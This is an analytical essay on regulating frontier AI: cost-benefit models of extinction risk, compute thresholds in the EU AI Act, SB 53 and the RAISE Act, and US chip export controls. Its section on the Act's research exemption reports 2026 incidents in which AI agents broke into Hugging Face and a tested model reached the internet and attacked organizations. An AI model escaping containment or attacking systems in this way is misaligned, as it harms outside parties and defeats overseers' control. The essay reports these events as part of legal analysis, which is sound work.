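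A tax set at the right level might still work much like a ban. If a disaster would do $50 trillion of harm, the tax in this example should be $5 trillion for every 10^27 FLOP, which few developers could pay.

Weitzman also gives reasons to prefer quantity limits to prices when knowledge is poor. If the regulator's uncertainty about how strongly developers will respond to a price has a standard deviation as large as the average response, the first term of the formula doubles, and the +0.25 in the example above falls to zero. Prices work best with many producers whose costs vary independently, because those who can cut back cheaply will do most of the cutting. But frontier AI has only a few developers, and they use similar methods.

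In *Prices versus Quantities across Jurisdictions*, Weitzman (2019) finds that when several governments are involved, each can still use the original criterion to choose its instrument, as long as their uncertainties are independent. But each government applies the criterion to its own costs and benefits, so a country that ignores harm to foreigners may choose a tax where a cap would be better for the world as a whole.

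### How much risk is faster growth worth?

Weitzman's formula does not determine how much risk society should accept. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asks when society should use a technology that could make everyone much richer or kill everyone.

In Jones's first model, each year of using AI raises consumption by 10 percent but carries a 1 percent chance of extinction. Society should keep using AI as long as the growth rate divided by the risk, here 10, is greater than the value of a year of life measured in years of consumption. For an average American that value is now about 6, because policymakers value a year of life at about $250,000 and a person consumes about $40,000 a year. As people get richer, a year of life becomes worth more years of consumption, and once that value reaches 10, society should stop using AI.

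When society should stop using AI depends heavily on risk aversion, the rate at which extra consumption loses its value. With a risk aversion of 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being. In that case, society should use AI for 40 years, by which time people are 55 times richer and have run a one-in-three risk of extinction. With a risk aversion of 2, each doubling adds only half as much as the one before, so society should stop after four and a half years, when people are 57 percent richer and the total risk of extinction has reached 4 percent.

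If the annual risk is 2 percent instead of 1, growth divided by risk is 5, which is less than 6, so society should never start, whichever of these levels of risk aversion is right. A cost-benefit test can therefore recommend a ban, and in this model one extra percentage point of annual risk is enough for it to do so. Jones says the 1 and 2 percent figures are "completely made up."

A second model treats extinction as a single gamble at the moment society adopts AI. Without AI, consumption grows 2 percent a year and 1 percent of people die each year. The table gives the highest risk of extinction worth accepting:

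| Risk aversion | Growth rises to 10% | Growth rises to 10% and death rate halves | Unlimited consumption at once | Unlimited consumption and death rate halves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

The top row allows more risk than the 22 percent at which the hypothetical firm of the previous section would stop, even though Jones counts everyone's losses. The lower rows are much stricter, and even unlimited wealth can't justify an 8 percent risk when risk aversion is 2. Well-being then has a ceiling. On a scale where an American today is at 6, the ceiling is 7, so infinite wealth adds only a seventh of the maximum, or about 14 percent. Ordinary growth would eventually deliver part of that gain anyway, which halves the acceptable risk to 7.1 percent.

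Better health affects how much risk is acceptable far more than money does, because the gain and the possible loss are both measured in lives. In the model, halving the death rate would double life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, and people might reasonably accept a large risk for that.

Many people think human extinction would be much worse than the same number of deaths spread over time. Jones models a 10 percent chance of extinction as equivalent to the certain death of 10 percent of the population, but acknowledges that dropping this assumption could lower the acceptable risk. Caring more about the future can either lower or raise the acceptable risk. With unlimited consumption and a risk aversion of 2, a lower discount rate cuts it from 7 to 3 percent if AI does nothing for health, but raises it from 30 to 91 percent if AI halves the death rate. People should be suspicious of the assumptions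 behind a test that a 91 percent chance of extinction can pass, at least when they apply it to lives in the distant future.

### Spending on safety and the cost of a ban

Governments could also reduce the risk without stopping AI. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that developers will build AI and asks how much reducing the risk is worth. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's US output per person.

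The main case assumes a 1 percent risk of extinction over ten years and that spending could remove up to half of that risk. Spending a year's GDP would eliminate half of the removable part. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for the decade, which lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. This calculation ignores future generations. Counting one future generation as large as the present one raises the best spending level to 29.5 percent of GDP a year.

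Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different values for the risk, the effectiveness of spending and other uncertain quantities. The optimal amount of spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the simulations, because the risk was too small or the spending did too little. Jones kept risk aversion at 2 throughout, so the simulations do not test the assumption that mattered so much in the earlier paper. In an interview with Gilson (2026), Jones suggested that a tax on GPUs could fund safety research.

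Shulman and Thornley reach a similar conclusion with the government's methods. They propose a ten-year program against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters that would cost less than $400 billion. They assume it would lower the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people by 0.1 percentage points, which would save about 181,500 American lives on average. At a cautious $7 million per life, that is worth $1.27 trillion, or $646 billion after ten years of discounting at 7 percent. With assumptions they consider more realistic, the benefits are over 20 times the costs.

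The 0.1 percentage point figure is the weak point because it is a judgment with no data behind it. The program also has little to do with limiting AI. Of the roughly $320 billion that Shulman and Thornley itemize, about $300 billion is for biological threats and at most $10 billion is for AI safety and governance. They warn that very cautious regulation of technology could deprive people of cures and useful products.

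Those forgone benefits are the main economic argument against a ban, and they could be very large. By Jones's figures, eliminating a 1 percent risk of extinction is worth about 1.2 years of GDP. If AI would otherwise have raised growth from 2 to 4 percent a year, a ten-year ban that eliminated this risk would cost about 1.3 years of GDP over the decade and narrowly fail the test. If the risk were 2 percent, the ban would pass easily.

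Lost medical progress could matter even more. If AI would halve a 1 percent death rate immediately, an additional 0.5 percent of the population would die for each year of delay. A ten-year ban would then have to lower the risk of extinction by about 5 percentage points to offset those deaths, and a one-year pause by half a point. These assumptions are optimistic about AI, since new treatments take time to develop and test. Most of the people saved would also be old, with fewer years left to lose than the average victim of an extinction. Even so, the deaths caused by delay are a large part of the comparison, and a case for a ban is incomplete if it leaves them out.

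### Risks without reliable probabilities

All these calculations need a probability of disaster. Sunstein, in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, distinguishes risk, where people can assign probabilities, from uncertainty, where they cannot, and traces the distinction to work by John Maynard Keynes and Frank Knight in 1921. An AI catastrophe looks like a case of uncertainty, since it has no track record. Farber (2022), in *Catastrophic Uncertainty and Regulatory Impact Analysis*, warns that ignoring such catastrophes because nobody can quantify them could seriously skew an analysis.

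Weitzman found a different problem in 2009, in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*. Its "dismal theorem" concerns risks with fat tails, meaning the probability of a disaster falls only slowly as its size increases. Suppose there is a 1 in 100 chance of losing $1 trillion, a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing $10 trillion, and so on. Each possible loss adds $10 billion to the expected loss, so the total grows without limit. If each loss were instead a hundredth as likely as the one before, the total would settle at about $11 billion. Weitzman showed that when people have little data about a risk and are averse to very low consumption, the value of protection can be infinite in the same way.

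A government cannot base decisions on an infinite benefit, because it would justify any cost. An analyst can avoid infinity by setting a maximum loss, such as the value of all American lives, which is about $3.9 quadrillion at $11.8 million each. One percent of that is $39 trillion. But the result then depends on the chosen maximum and on a guess about the extreme tail, where there is no evidence.

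Officials could ignore probabilities and follow the maximin rule, choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues in *Maximin* (2020) that this is generally a bad idea for regulation because it is likely to reduce well-being. The rule would forbid an AI system that could cure cancer if there were a one-in-a-billion chance that it would kill everyone. A ban also has a worst case, such as a pandemic that better AI would have stopped. If the worst case is extinction with or without a ban, the rule gives no guidance.

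Sunstein finds maximin attractive in some circumstances, such as when the worst cases are very bad and not improbable. An ordinary cost-benefit test might support eliminating those risks anyway. He has also proposed several versions of a precautionary principle for catastrophic risks, though he criticizes the principle in general. In a moderate version, a government would pay more than the expected loss for a margin of safety, as homeowners do when they buy insurance, but would still consider the cost of the protection.

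Phillips-Robins (2022), in *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis*, defends cost-benefit analysis even for catastrophic risks. People who say they can't estimate the chance of a terrorist attack on the subway still decide whether to take the train, and so act as though they had an estimate. Regulators also have to decide, and it is better for them to state their numbers openly. This is a good argument for writing a number down, but the number may still be wrong. One official could put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 0.1 percent and another at 10 percent, and both could follow Circular A-4 correctly. Phillips-Robins accepts that officials should not rely on the numbers alone and wants them to explain their reasons in words as well.

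### Who does the sum

Even with ordinary regulations, the result can depend on who does the analysis and what they leave out. Leiserson describes measures against tax avoidance that the US Treasury announced in 2024 and expected to raise more than $100 billion over ten years. When the next administration moved to reverse part of the plan, it found only one economic effect, a $163 million saving in compliance costs for businesses. It could leave out the lost tax revenue because cost-benefit analysis treats taxes as transfers from one group to another. In *Phantom Deregulatory Savings*, Farber (2026) uses the phrase "a house of cards" to describe the Environmental Protection Agency's claims about the savings from repealing major environmental rules.

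The test gives officials even more discretion over AI. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median estimate of existential risk was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question. With a risk aversion of 2, either figure is too high if AI only speeds up growth, but comfortably acceptable if it also halves the death rate. Whether an official lets developers proceed therefore depends on whether the official trusts their medical forecasts. It also depends on whose preferences the official counts because, as Jones points out, people with very low incomes have more to gain from growth and would accept more risk than rich people would.

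Supporters of a hard limit can therefore accept cost-benefit reasoning and say that they have already done the analysis and it favors a ban. They can add that officials who repeat the analysis for every new model will depend on evidence from companies that want a particular answer. Opponents can reply that a legislature's analysis may be no better and is much harder to correct.

When the evidence leaves the risk uncertain, the burden of proof may decide the outcome. Suppose the evidence is consistent with any risk from 1 to 10 percent, and society should proceed only if the risk is below 5 percent. If an agency has to prove that a ban is worthwhile, it will fail, and the developer will go ahead. If the developer instead has to prove that its system is worth the risk, it will also fail, and nobody will build the system.

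## Compute thresholds in European and American law

The EU's AI Act puts part of that burden on the developer. Its central rule, set out in *Article 51* of the European Commission's online edition, presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high impact capabilities" and so poses a systemic risk. To rebut this, the developer only has to show that its model is less capable or less dangerous than the law presumes, which is much easier than showing that the model is worth the risk. If it fails, it can still build and sell the model, but with more duties.

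American lawmakers have mostly drawn their lines ten times higher and attached much smaller penalties.

### The two European lines

The lower European threshold, 10^23 FLOP, helps to identify general-purpose AI models. The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set this number. The Act itself gives only a loose definition, based on a model's "significant generality". Under the guidelines, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 FLOP and it can produce text or speech, or turn text into images or video. By the formula in the first section, a model with a billion parameters reaches the threshold after training on about 17 trillion tokens.

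The Commission allows exceptions to the compute threshold in both directions. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP is not general-purpose if it can only play chess or transcribe speech. A model below the threshold is still general-purpose if it can do a wide range of tasks.

Developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that open-source developers are exempt from some of the documentation duties unless the model poses a systemic risk.

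Above 10^25 FLOP, the developer must also test the model, including by deliberately trying to make it misbehave, and must assess and reduce systemic risks. It must report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Llama 3.1 405B, at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, is at nearly four times the threshold, but Meta released it before August 2025 and so has until August 2027 to comply.

A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the compute threshold or learning that it will. Under the guidelines, the developer should estimate the total compute before the main training run begins. The notification must give the figure to two significant digits and explain how the developer calculated it. The Commission may learn about a model months before it exists. An authority enforcing a compute cap would need this early notice, but the Commission can't use it to forbid the run.

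### Rebutting the presumption

A developer seeking to avoid the extra duties has to send its arguments with the notification. The European Commission's *Article 52* requires it to show that, "exceptionally", its model poses no systemic risk. The guidelines suggest supporting these arguments with benchmark results, or forecast results if the model is unfinished.

A developer can probably argue most easily that its model is out of date. High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and the Commission expects that level to rise over time. A new model trained with 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP would be far behind today's best, so its developer would have a reasonable argument. The argument would be much harder to make for a model trained with 10^27 FLOP, because the Commission also considers how far a model exceeds the threshold.

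A developer cannot escape the classification by promising safeguards, such as having its model refuse dangerous requests, although it can use them to meet its duty to reduce risk. A developer that contests the classification must keep meeting its duties until the Commission tells it that it accepts the argument. If the facts later change substantially, the developer must notify the Commission again.

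The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 FLOP as a systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are comparable to those of models above the threshold. The developer can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons. The Commission can change the threshold to reflect better algorithms or hardware without a new act of parliament. In practice, the threshold therefore works much as Heim and Koessler recommended, as a first filter that is easy to apply.

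### When someone else modifies a model

Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that adapts another company's model takes on a provider's duties only if its changes use more than a third of the compute used to train the original. For Llama 3.1 405B, a third is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, which would cost around $9 million at the 2024 prices quoted earlier.

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* gives the lines as a third of 10^23 FLOP for general-purpose models and a third of 10^25 for those with systemic risk. These are the figures for an original that has only just reached the threshold. A company that modifies a systemic-risk model this heavily has to meet all the systemic-risk duties. With other general-purpose models, it need only document its own changes.

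The rule spares thousands of small firms pointless paperwork, but it is a weak safeguard. Ordinary fine-tuning uses around 1 percent of the original model's training compute, and a provider's duties apply only at about 30 percent. Someone who fine-tunes an open model to stop refusing dangerous requests would therefore take on none of those duties.

### What the Commission can do to a developer

Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these rules. It can demand documents and ask for access to a model to evaluate it. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can do this before a model's release. The European Commission's *Article 93* also lets it ask a developer to reduce a risk, restrict sales of a model, or withdraw it from the market.

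The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum fine at 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million figure applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. A developer with revenue of $100 billion a year could be fined up to $3 billion. If it was worth $1.75 trillion, like the firm in the earlier example, that would be about 0.17 percent of its value, and it could treat the fine as a cost of doing business.

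Losing the European market would cost more. If the same developer earned a fifth of its revenue in the EU, and all of that depended on the model, a year's withdrawal would cost it $20 billion in sales. But under the Act the Commission only "may request" withdrawal, and the penalty for refusing, under Article 101, is the same 3 percent fine. A developer that expected to earn much more than that in Europe might refuse, although defying a regulator has other drawbacks, and the Commission could presumably fine it again.

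In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, the European Commission says it prefers technical discussions with developers and keeps its formal powers for cases where those are not enough. A developer can offer commitments, which the Commission may make binding. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must share its preliminary findings and hear the developer's side. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

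### Does the Act cover a model that nobody has released?

The first serious use of these powers concerns the escapes of summer 2026. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which led to California's lawsuit. Anthropic disclosed that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organizations. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that the Commission is preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open in December 2026 or slip to January. Officially, the Commission says only that it is assessing the companies' answers to its requests for information.

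Both companies had already volunteered documents, but the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, found them insufficient, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). The office asks developers of the most advanced models, among other things, whether those models run in environments they cannot break out of. *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology news site Huxiu, reports that an earlier round of requests in August went to more than 30 developers.

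But both escapes happened during testing, and Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from a test. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* concludes that the Act regulates only models on the EU market, and lawyers cited by Constantin say the exemption means the Act does not cover testing. Huxiu adds that the Act defines a provider as someone who places a model on the market. On that reading, a company that never releases a model is not its provider and has no duties for it.

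The Commission could answer that, under its guidelines, a model's lifecycle begins with the main training run and the developer must assess risks throughout. It could also argue that early notification makes little sense if the law covers nothing before release. These are good arguments about a model that the developer later sells, or one that was already on sale when the test took place, but they are much weaker for a model that the developer never releases.

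The Commission might argue that using those models internally can amount to placing them on the market. It takes this position in its FAQ for models used in processes essential to a product or service that the company provides to others, so an unreleased model that writes the code for a public chatbot might qualify. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) sets out four ways to read the Act as covering internal use, along with the objections, of which the one based on the scientific research exception is particularly complex. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies not to assume that an in-house model is exempt. Whether the Act covers internal use matters for the Hugging Face case because OpenAI found in its own technical report that an internal research model had the "broadest confirmed role" in it.

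*EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny* notes that the exemption has an exception for testing in real-world conditions. Relying on that exception looks like the least promising of the arguments, because the phrase more naturally describes a planned trial, and OpenAI had not meant to run a test on Hugging Face's servers, even though they were real-world systems.

People who spoke to Bloomberg suggested treating the incidents instead as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The Commission would then not have to show that the escape itself broke the law, but the Act would still have to apply to the model. Only the Court of Justice can settle that question. Even a win for the Commission might not settle later cases. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face incident but that developers may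 not have to report future ones.

If the companies are right, the law does the least to regulate the models that particularly worry supporters of a hard limit. Andrš points out that recursive self-improvement often involves internal use. A developer could train a model far above 10^25 FLOP, use it only to build its successor, and have few obligations to the Commission until it sold a product.

### The American lines

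President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, contained the first compute threshold to take effect, according to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*. Developers training a model with more than 10^26 operations had to report their plans, security measures and safety test results to the federal government. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23 operations. The order also covered owners of computing clusters capable of 10^20 operations per second, which could perform 10^26 operations in about 12 days at full speed. The order set no fines of its own. President Trump revoked it on returning to office in January 2025.

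In 2024, California's legislature tried to impose stronger rules through Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047), which covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. The bill would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, and it would have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties. Courts could have imposed a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the training compute for a violation that caused serious harm, or up to 30 percent for a repeat violation.

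SB 1047 also treated a covered model as a new one if someone fine-tuned it with more than 3 × 10^25 FLOP. The European threshold is one third of the original model's training compute, which is close to SB 1047's figure for a model trained with 10^26 FLOP but about 11 times as high for one trained with 10^27 FLOP. SB 1047's fixed threshold therefore becomes the stricter rule as models grow.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, partly because it covered only the largest and most expensive models when smaller, specialized ones might be just as dangerous. This is a fair criticism of compute thresholds, and Hooker makes a similar one, but it is an odd reason to leave the largest models unregulated.

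Newsom signed a milder law, SB 53, in 2025, which took effect in January 2026. The threshold is again 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The law covers developers as soon as they start a training run that they intend to take past the threshold. Llama 3.1 405B used 38 percent of that amount, so the law does not cover it.

All developers above the threshold must publish a report when they release a model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Those with revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, and send the state summaries of their assessments of risks from internal use. California therefore explicitly requires information about unreleased models, whose treatment is disputed in Europe.

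Large developers face a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation, including a failure to follow their own framework. Because they write the framework, they in effect set their own limits. They may also change the framework, as long as they publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days.

New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in 2025, would have banned the deployment of models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that the legislature bring it closer to SB 53. The amended law keeps the 10^26 threshold and requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours, but it drops the ban and cuts the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million. It takes effect in January 2027.

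Two American legislatures have voted to forbid the release of unreasonably dangerous models, but neither ban took effect. Both would have required a judgment about whether each model was unreasonably dangerous, and would still have allowed anyone to train one.

Other states may go further. Huxiu reports that under Illinois's AI Safety Measures Act, development as well as deployment triggers regulation. Huxiu also describes a move toward annual outside audits, although the main disclosure duties still apply when a developer deploys a model.

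In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and asked for proposals for a federal law to override them. But an executive order cannot repeal a state statute, and only Congress or a court can release developers from SB 53 or the RAISE Act.

### How many models, and how much money

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI training, counted 81 models above 10^23 FLOP in April 2024 and more than 30 above 10^25 in June 2025. Only a few of those, including xAI's Grok 3, had passed 10^26. These totals are estimates, since many developers no longer publish their training compute, and they are certainly higher now. The AI Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, which should eventually give a better count for the European threshold.

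The tenfold gap between the European and American thresholds equals about a year and a half of growth at the rate seen between 2010 and 2024, when the compute used for leading models grew four- to fivefold a year. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* projects between 45 and 148 models above 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2028. It also projects that a threshold that moves with the frontier, covering any model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far, would capture only about 14 to 16 models a year.

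The penalties differ far more than the thresholds do. The table shows what each law could cost a developer with annual revenue of $100 billion:

| Law | Compute line (FLOP) | Maximum penalty | Share of revenue | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^23 and 10^25 | $3 billion | 3% | Enforceable since August 2026 |
| Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 | None of its own | – | Revoked in January 2025 |
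| SB 1047 | 10^26 | $30 million for a repeat, on a $100 million training run | 0.03% | Vetoed in 2024 |
| SB 53 | 10^26 | $1 million per violation | 0.001% | In force since January 2026 |
| RAISE Act | 10^26 | $3 million for a repeat | 0.003% | Takes effect in January 2027 |

For a company worth $1.75 trillion, a $1 million penalty is like a six-cent fine for a person with $100,000. Fines could add up over many violations, and bad publicity may worry a developer more than the money. Penalties of this size will not stop a project with a large expected payoff, but they may be enough to make developers disclose information, which is most of what the American laws require.

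### What European law does ban

The AI Act also prohibits some uses of AI outright. Article 1, reproduced in the ETO AGORA archive of AI laws, lists "prohibitions of certain AI practices" among the Act's contents. Article 5 bans, among other things, using AI to score people on their social behavior in ways that lead to unjustified treatment, or to build face-recognition databases by scraping pictures indiscriminately from the internet. Employers may not use AI to read their workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons.

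These are hard limits, and they carry the Act's heaviest fines. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* gives the maximum as €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For the developer in the table, that would be $7 billion.

Article 5 of the EU AI Act bans uses of AI and does not mention compute or architecture. A developer could train a model of any design with 10^28 FLOP without breaching it, while a city could breach it by scoring its residents with a program small enough to run on a laptop.

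## American chip export controls as a physical limit

The compute thresholds in European and American law rely mostly on developers to report their own FLOP. Since October 2022, the United States has also used a more physical method, keeping the best AI chips out of certain countries, above all China. Exporters need a license from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which can refuse. A developer without the chips can't do the training run, even if it expects to earn a lot from the model and has little fear of a lawsuit.

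These controls are the main existing case of limiting AI by restricting hardware, and they have a four-year record of enforcement and evasion.

### The 2022 rule and the chips that passed it

The first rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), was meant to slow China's military modernization, including its work on nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, and to hinder mass surveillance. The bureau would deny most license applications by default, so the rule came close to a hard limit on the chips it covered. The rule also restricted sales of chipmaking equipment, because China could otherwise try to make the chips itself.

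A chip needed a license only if it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) or more and its speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, was at least 4,800. Nvidia's A100 met both conditions, with a transfer rate of 600 GB/s and a score of 4,992 (312 trillion operations per second × 16 bits).

The transfer rate matters because a large training run spreads one model over thousands of chips, which constantly send each other results. If the links are slow, the chips spend time waiting. But the rule covers only chips that meet both of its conditions, so a designer can avoid it by changing either one. Nvidia reduced the transfer rate, which was the smaller sacrifice. It sold Chinese customers the A800, a version of the A100 with a transfer rate of 400 GB/s, according to The Express Tribune. The company said the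 chip met the government's "clear test". Fortune (2023) reports that Nvidia did the same with its next chip, the H100, and called the Chinese version the H800.

The H800 did arithmetic about three times as fast as the A100, which BIS had banned. Within months of the ban, Chinese companies could therefore legally buy a chip that was much better in most respects.

The Chinese developer DeepSeek showed how well the H800 worked. Its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes training a model on 2,048 of the chips, with 20 of each chip's 132 processing units (15 percent) reserved for communication, a real but manageable loss. DeepSeek-V3 has 37 billion active parameters and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so by the usual formula its training took 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. It beat Llama 3.1 405B on most of the tests in the report with less than a tenth of the training compute.

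### Total Processing Performance

BIS rewrote the rule in October 2023, after concluding that chips outside the original limits could train AI models nearly as well as those inside. National Law Review (2023) notes that the new version dropped the transfer rate as a test. It relies instead on two measures that the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) defines:

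Total Processing Performance (TPP) = trillions of operations per second × bit length

performance density = TPP / die area in square millimeters

The die is the piece of silicon that holds the chip's circuits, and only the parts made with modern, non-planar transistors count toward its area. Multiplying operations per second by bit length makes speeds at different bit lengths comparable. A chip can typically do twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones, so both usually give the same TPP. When the TPP values differ, the highest counts.

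A data-center chip falls in the top tier if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its performance density is at least 5.92.

For the H100, Nvidia lists a 16-bit speed of 1,979 trillion operations per second. That figure assumes "sparsity", a shortcut that skips some multiplications by zero. The speed is half as high without it, according to a footnote in an earlier datasheet from Nvidia (2024). BIS uses the lower figure. The TPP is therefore 989.5 × 16 = 15,832, more than three times the limit. The die measures 814 square millimeters, which gives a performance density of 19.4.

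Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, does 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s China-Compliant H20 GPU Has 41% Fewer Cores & 28% Lower Performance*. Its TPP is therefore 148 × 16 = 2,368. On a die of the same size, its performance density is 2.9, matching the figure in TweakTown's *NVIDIA's tweaked H20 AI GPU enters mass production in Q2 2024* (2024).

Nvidia set the H20's TPP at 2,368 to keep the chip below the 2023 rule's lower tier, under which an exporter to China had to notify BIS in advance and wait up to 25 days for an answer. That tier covers data-center chips with a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, and those with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. The H20's TPP is about 1 percent below the first threshold, and its density is 9 percent below the second.

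| Chip | TPP | Performance density | Transfer rate (GB/s) | Covered in 2022? | Covered in 2023? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 600 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H100 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 900 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | 15,832 | 19.4 | Below 600 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 900 | No | No |

The density test exists because a buyer could otherwise link many small chips to do the work of a large one. If a designer divided the H100 into five chips, each would have a TPP of 3,166, well below 4,800, but its density would still be 19.4, so it would need a license. Ten chips would have a TPP of 1,583 each, and neither test would cover them, though making ten chips do the work of one wastes time and power.

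The new limits had a serious effect on training. A developer needs almost seven H20s to match the arithmetic of one H100, and they cost about $80,000 at the $12,000 each that Wccftech reports.

During inference, a chip has to read the model's parameters from memory to write each token, and this often takes longer than the arithmetic. The H20 reads memory about 19 percent faster than the H100, at 4 terabytes per second compared with 3.35. That fits an early calculation by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis that one of Nvidia's new chips for China ran language models over 20 percent faster than the H100. TPP doesn't count memory speed, so the H20 could comply with the rule and still outperform the banned H100 at inference, which AI companies increasingly need chips for.

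BIS designed the 2023 rule to stop workarounds, and it did stop the A800 and H800. But engineers can always work out from a published numerical limit exactly what they may build. The best a regulator can do is choose a measure that engineers can satisfy only by making the chip worse at what the regulator wants to restrict. TPP does this quite well for training, unlike the transfer rate, which did it badly.

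### A worldwide rule that never took effect

The Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule in its last week, in January 2025. Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025) explains that it would have required licenses for advanced chips worldwide. Close allies would have had easy access, and most other countries a quota of 790 million TPP through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s, with more for companies that won special approval. For much of the world, the rule would have capped how much of this hardware each country could import. According to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, the aim was to keep advanced AI from malicious actors while giving access to countries and companies that accepted security conditions.

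The rule also covered model weights, or parameters. Exporters would have needed a license for the weights of any model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, unless the developer had published them. The limit applied to exports and did not stop anyone from training such a model in the United States.

Model weights are much harder to control than chips. At two bytes per parameter, Llama 3.1 405B takes up 810 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive and can cross a border over the internet.

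Most of the rule was due to take effect on May 15, 2025. That month, after protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The formal repeal did not come until November 2026.

Chinese companies with subsidiaries in places like Malaysia may have used the gap between those dates to buy Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips without licenses, as Quartz (2026) describes. On May 31, 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) issued guidance that companies with a Chinese parent still needed licenses wherever they operated, because that requirement predated the Diffusion Rule. BIS presented this as a clarification, but some exporters had apparently understood the law differently for a year.

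### From a ban to a price

The US government also tightened and then loosened its controls on sales to China itself. In April 2025, it required Nvidia to get a license to sell the H20 there. By August, it had agreed to grant licenses, and Nvidia had agreed to give the government 15 percent of the revenue. In December, President Trump said Nvidia could sell the H200, a much more powerful chip, to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25 percent.

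A seller who can get a license by paying a share of revenue faces something more like a tax than a ban. If the danger of a Chinese military model is large enough to justify prohibiting the sale, collecting 25 percent of the chip's price does not reduce that danger.

On January 15, 2026, BIS formally replaced its presumption of denial with case-by-case review for certain chips, the law firm Baker McKenzie reports. The exporter must certify that American customers have enough supply. It must also guard against misuse through remote access and have a third party test the chips in the United States. The change covers chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s, according to Compute Law Blog.

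The H200 is well below the limit. Nvidia lists the same arithmetic speed for it as for the H100, so its TPP is also 15,832. AMD's MI325X is just below the limit, with a TPP of about 20,900. Nvidia designed chips to comply with the 2022 and 2023 limits, but this time BIS seems to have set the limit to allow chips that already existed.

### Renting chips in other countries

A Chinese developer can use chips it doesn't own by renting time on them in a Malaysian data center and sending its data over the internet. In its 2023 rule, BIS already cited credible reports that Chinese companies were using data centers abroad, and it asked cloud providers for ideas. The House of Representatives later voted 369 to 22 to close the gap, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*, but three years passed before a rule was issued.

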